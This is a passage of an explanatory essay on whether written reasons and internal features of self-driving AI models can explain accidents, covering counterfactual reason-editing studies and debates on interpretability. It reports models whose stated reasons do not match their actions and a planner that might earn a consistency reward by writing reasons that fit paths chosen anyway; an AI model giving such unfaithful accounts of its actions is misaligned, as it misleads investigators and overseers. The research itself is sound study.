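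Altering features has limits too. Copying a pattern of activity into a robot's network can show what the pattern can make the robot do, but not whether it caused a particular accident. Grant and colleagues also found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, probably because several features carry the same information. So a feature can be involved in a failure even if removing it changes nothing. To connect a feature to one accident, an investigator would have to run the network on the recorded inputs, alter the feature during that run, and compare the result with that of a random alteration of the same size.

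### Does the written reason govern the path?

NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 generates a sentence explaining its decision before it produces a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that people labeled such reasons and that the model was tested in a vehicle. One part of the network generates the sentence, and another turns the scene and the sentence into a path, so the sentence could affect the driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some other designs, the text and the path both come from the same image features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

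Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their reasons:

1. They recorded the reason and path a model produced for a scene.
2. They rewrote the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", left the images alone, and had the model produce a new path.
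3. They did the same with a paraphrase that kept the original meaning.
4. They subtracted the shift caused by the paraphrase from the shift caused by the rewrite. What remains is the effect of the meaning and not merely of different words.

They also deleted the reason. For comparison, they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres, with the paraphrase effect subtracted in the first two columns.

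| Model | Decision rewritten | Reason deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 |

The first three rows use one set of recorded drives, and ORION's row uses another. Alpamayo-1.5 is a later model with extra reinforcement learning. Giving it a false reason moved its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, and deleting the reason moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. The text can therefore influence that model's path, but the path is nearly the same without it. AutoVLA responded more to the presence of a reason than to its content.

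A car that responds only weakly to a false reason is not necessarily faulty. If a truck is blocking the right side of the lane, the car should not steer right just because somebody has altered a sentence. But if the images override the sentence, the sentence does not reliably explain why the car moved.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the written reasons had even less influence. For the same scene, it gave models reasons that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, and their paths stayed nearly identical as long as they had images or the car's past motion. It measured no influence for Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 metres. The two studies edited the reasons differently, which may explain part of the gap. Both found that other inputs matter much more than the text.

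### A reason can match the action without causing it

Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in each unedited reason with the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path agreed with its reason in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of drives and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5's agreed in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance. The measure may understate agreement for the Alpamayo models because their reasons often describe small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it started.

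AutoVLA's stated reasons nearly always matched its paths, but rewriting the decision had a fairly small effect on the path. The image could have led to both the word "left" and the path to the left, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the reason caused the action.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling a reason faithful only if it reflects how the policy chose the action. A reason must be consistent with both the scene and the action to be faithful, but that consistency is not enough. In one scene with an artificially added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

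To improve this, they trained a planner with a reward for consistency. On drives in Germany, which were not in the training data, 61% of its reasons passed every consistency check, compared with 43% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. They then added fires, falling cyclists and other hazards to 66 recorded scenes. Their planner's reason and path were both appropriate to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes against three, too few to establish an improvement.

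A planner rewarded for consistency between its stated reason and its path can earn that reward by letting the reason determine the path, or by learning to write a reason that fits a path it would have chosen anyway. After such training, agreement between the two is weaker evidence about the cause of a crash.

### When a written reason could serve as evidence

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb, and the log contains the sentence "Keep speed since the road ahead is clear." An investigator would first need to know that the driving network generated the sentence before it chose the path. If another program generated it afterwards, the sentence is only a guess. A replay would also have to reproduce the sentence and the path.

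The investigator could then change the sentence to "Stop for the pedestrian" and keep the images the same. If this makes the car brake and a paraphrase of the original sentence does not, the written reason affected the action in that scene. If the car still drives on, the sentence did not determine the action. Editing the pedestrian out of the images would instead test whether the network had responded to the person at all.

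A written reason can be useful even if it didn't determine the path. If the log contains "Slow for the pedestrian" but the car kept its speed, the network probably detected the person, and the investigator can look for a fault between detection and the path. Manalu and colleagues provide some support for this inference. When they edited out an object that a model had named, the model's new reason no longer mentioned it. It is less safe to infer that a network missed something because its reason doesn't mention it, since a network may respond to things without writing about them.

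### Does a high-stakes system need an explanation?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that an explanation simpler than the model it describes must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody can tell whether the case at hand is one of them. She also disputes the claim that interpretable models are less accurate. For example, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used in American courts.

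A model that uses age and criminal record is easier to interpret than one that uses camera pixels, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that identify bird species by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but driving through traffic is a much more complex task.

Her approach would help an accident inquiry most where a system makes decisions from meaningful quantities. In Tempe, investigators could read the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, but they could not see why the software had mislabelled her. A readable planner would explain more of such a crash, but not all of it. Partly readable designs can also be ambiguous. GTRS has a separate score for each aspect of driving, which Motzkus and Bernhard found easier to trace than iPAD's single score. But its traffic-light score is highest when there is no traffic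 light. If the car ran a red light with a high score, an investigator could not tell from the score whether the network had missed the light or wrongly judged the path to be legal.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defends opaque systems that have passed good tests. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He trusts measured accuracy and reliability for a specific use more than a plausible explanation, because medical theories have often been wrong.

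*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a pneumonia model that is a difficult case for London's view. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. Testing the model on similar records would have confirmed the pattern, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A defender of London's view can answer that the model's actual use needed testing, not just its predictions.

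Under London's standard, investigators would ask whether anyone had tested the car in this kind of glare and how it had performed. They can answer this without examining the inside of the network, and the answer could justify restricting where the car drives. But they would not know from it what repair was needed, and as Waymo's school-bus violations showed, a system can perform well on average and still have a specific fault.

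In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can explain single decisions. A heat map may mark part of a chest X-ray without showing what in that area mattered to the model, and doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues consider explanations more useful for checking a model's behaviour across many cases, and they recommend thorough validation for deciding whether to trust it.

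This is a strong objection to showing a jury a heat map or a written reason as the cause of a crash. It is a weaker objection to experiments on the network. A doctor has to act on one explanation, while an investigator can take months to form a hypothesis and test it by changing the image, the sentence or a feature. But the tests have to be reliable, and a method that correctly predicts whether a feature increases or decreases braking 61% of the time cannot support a finding about one crash.
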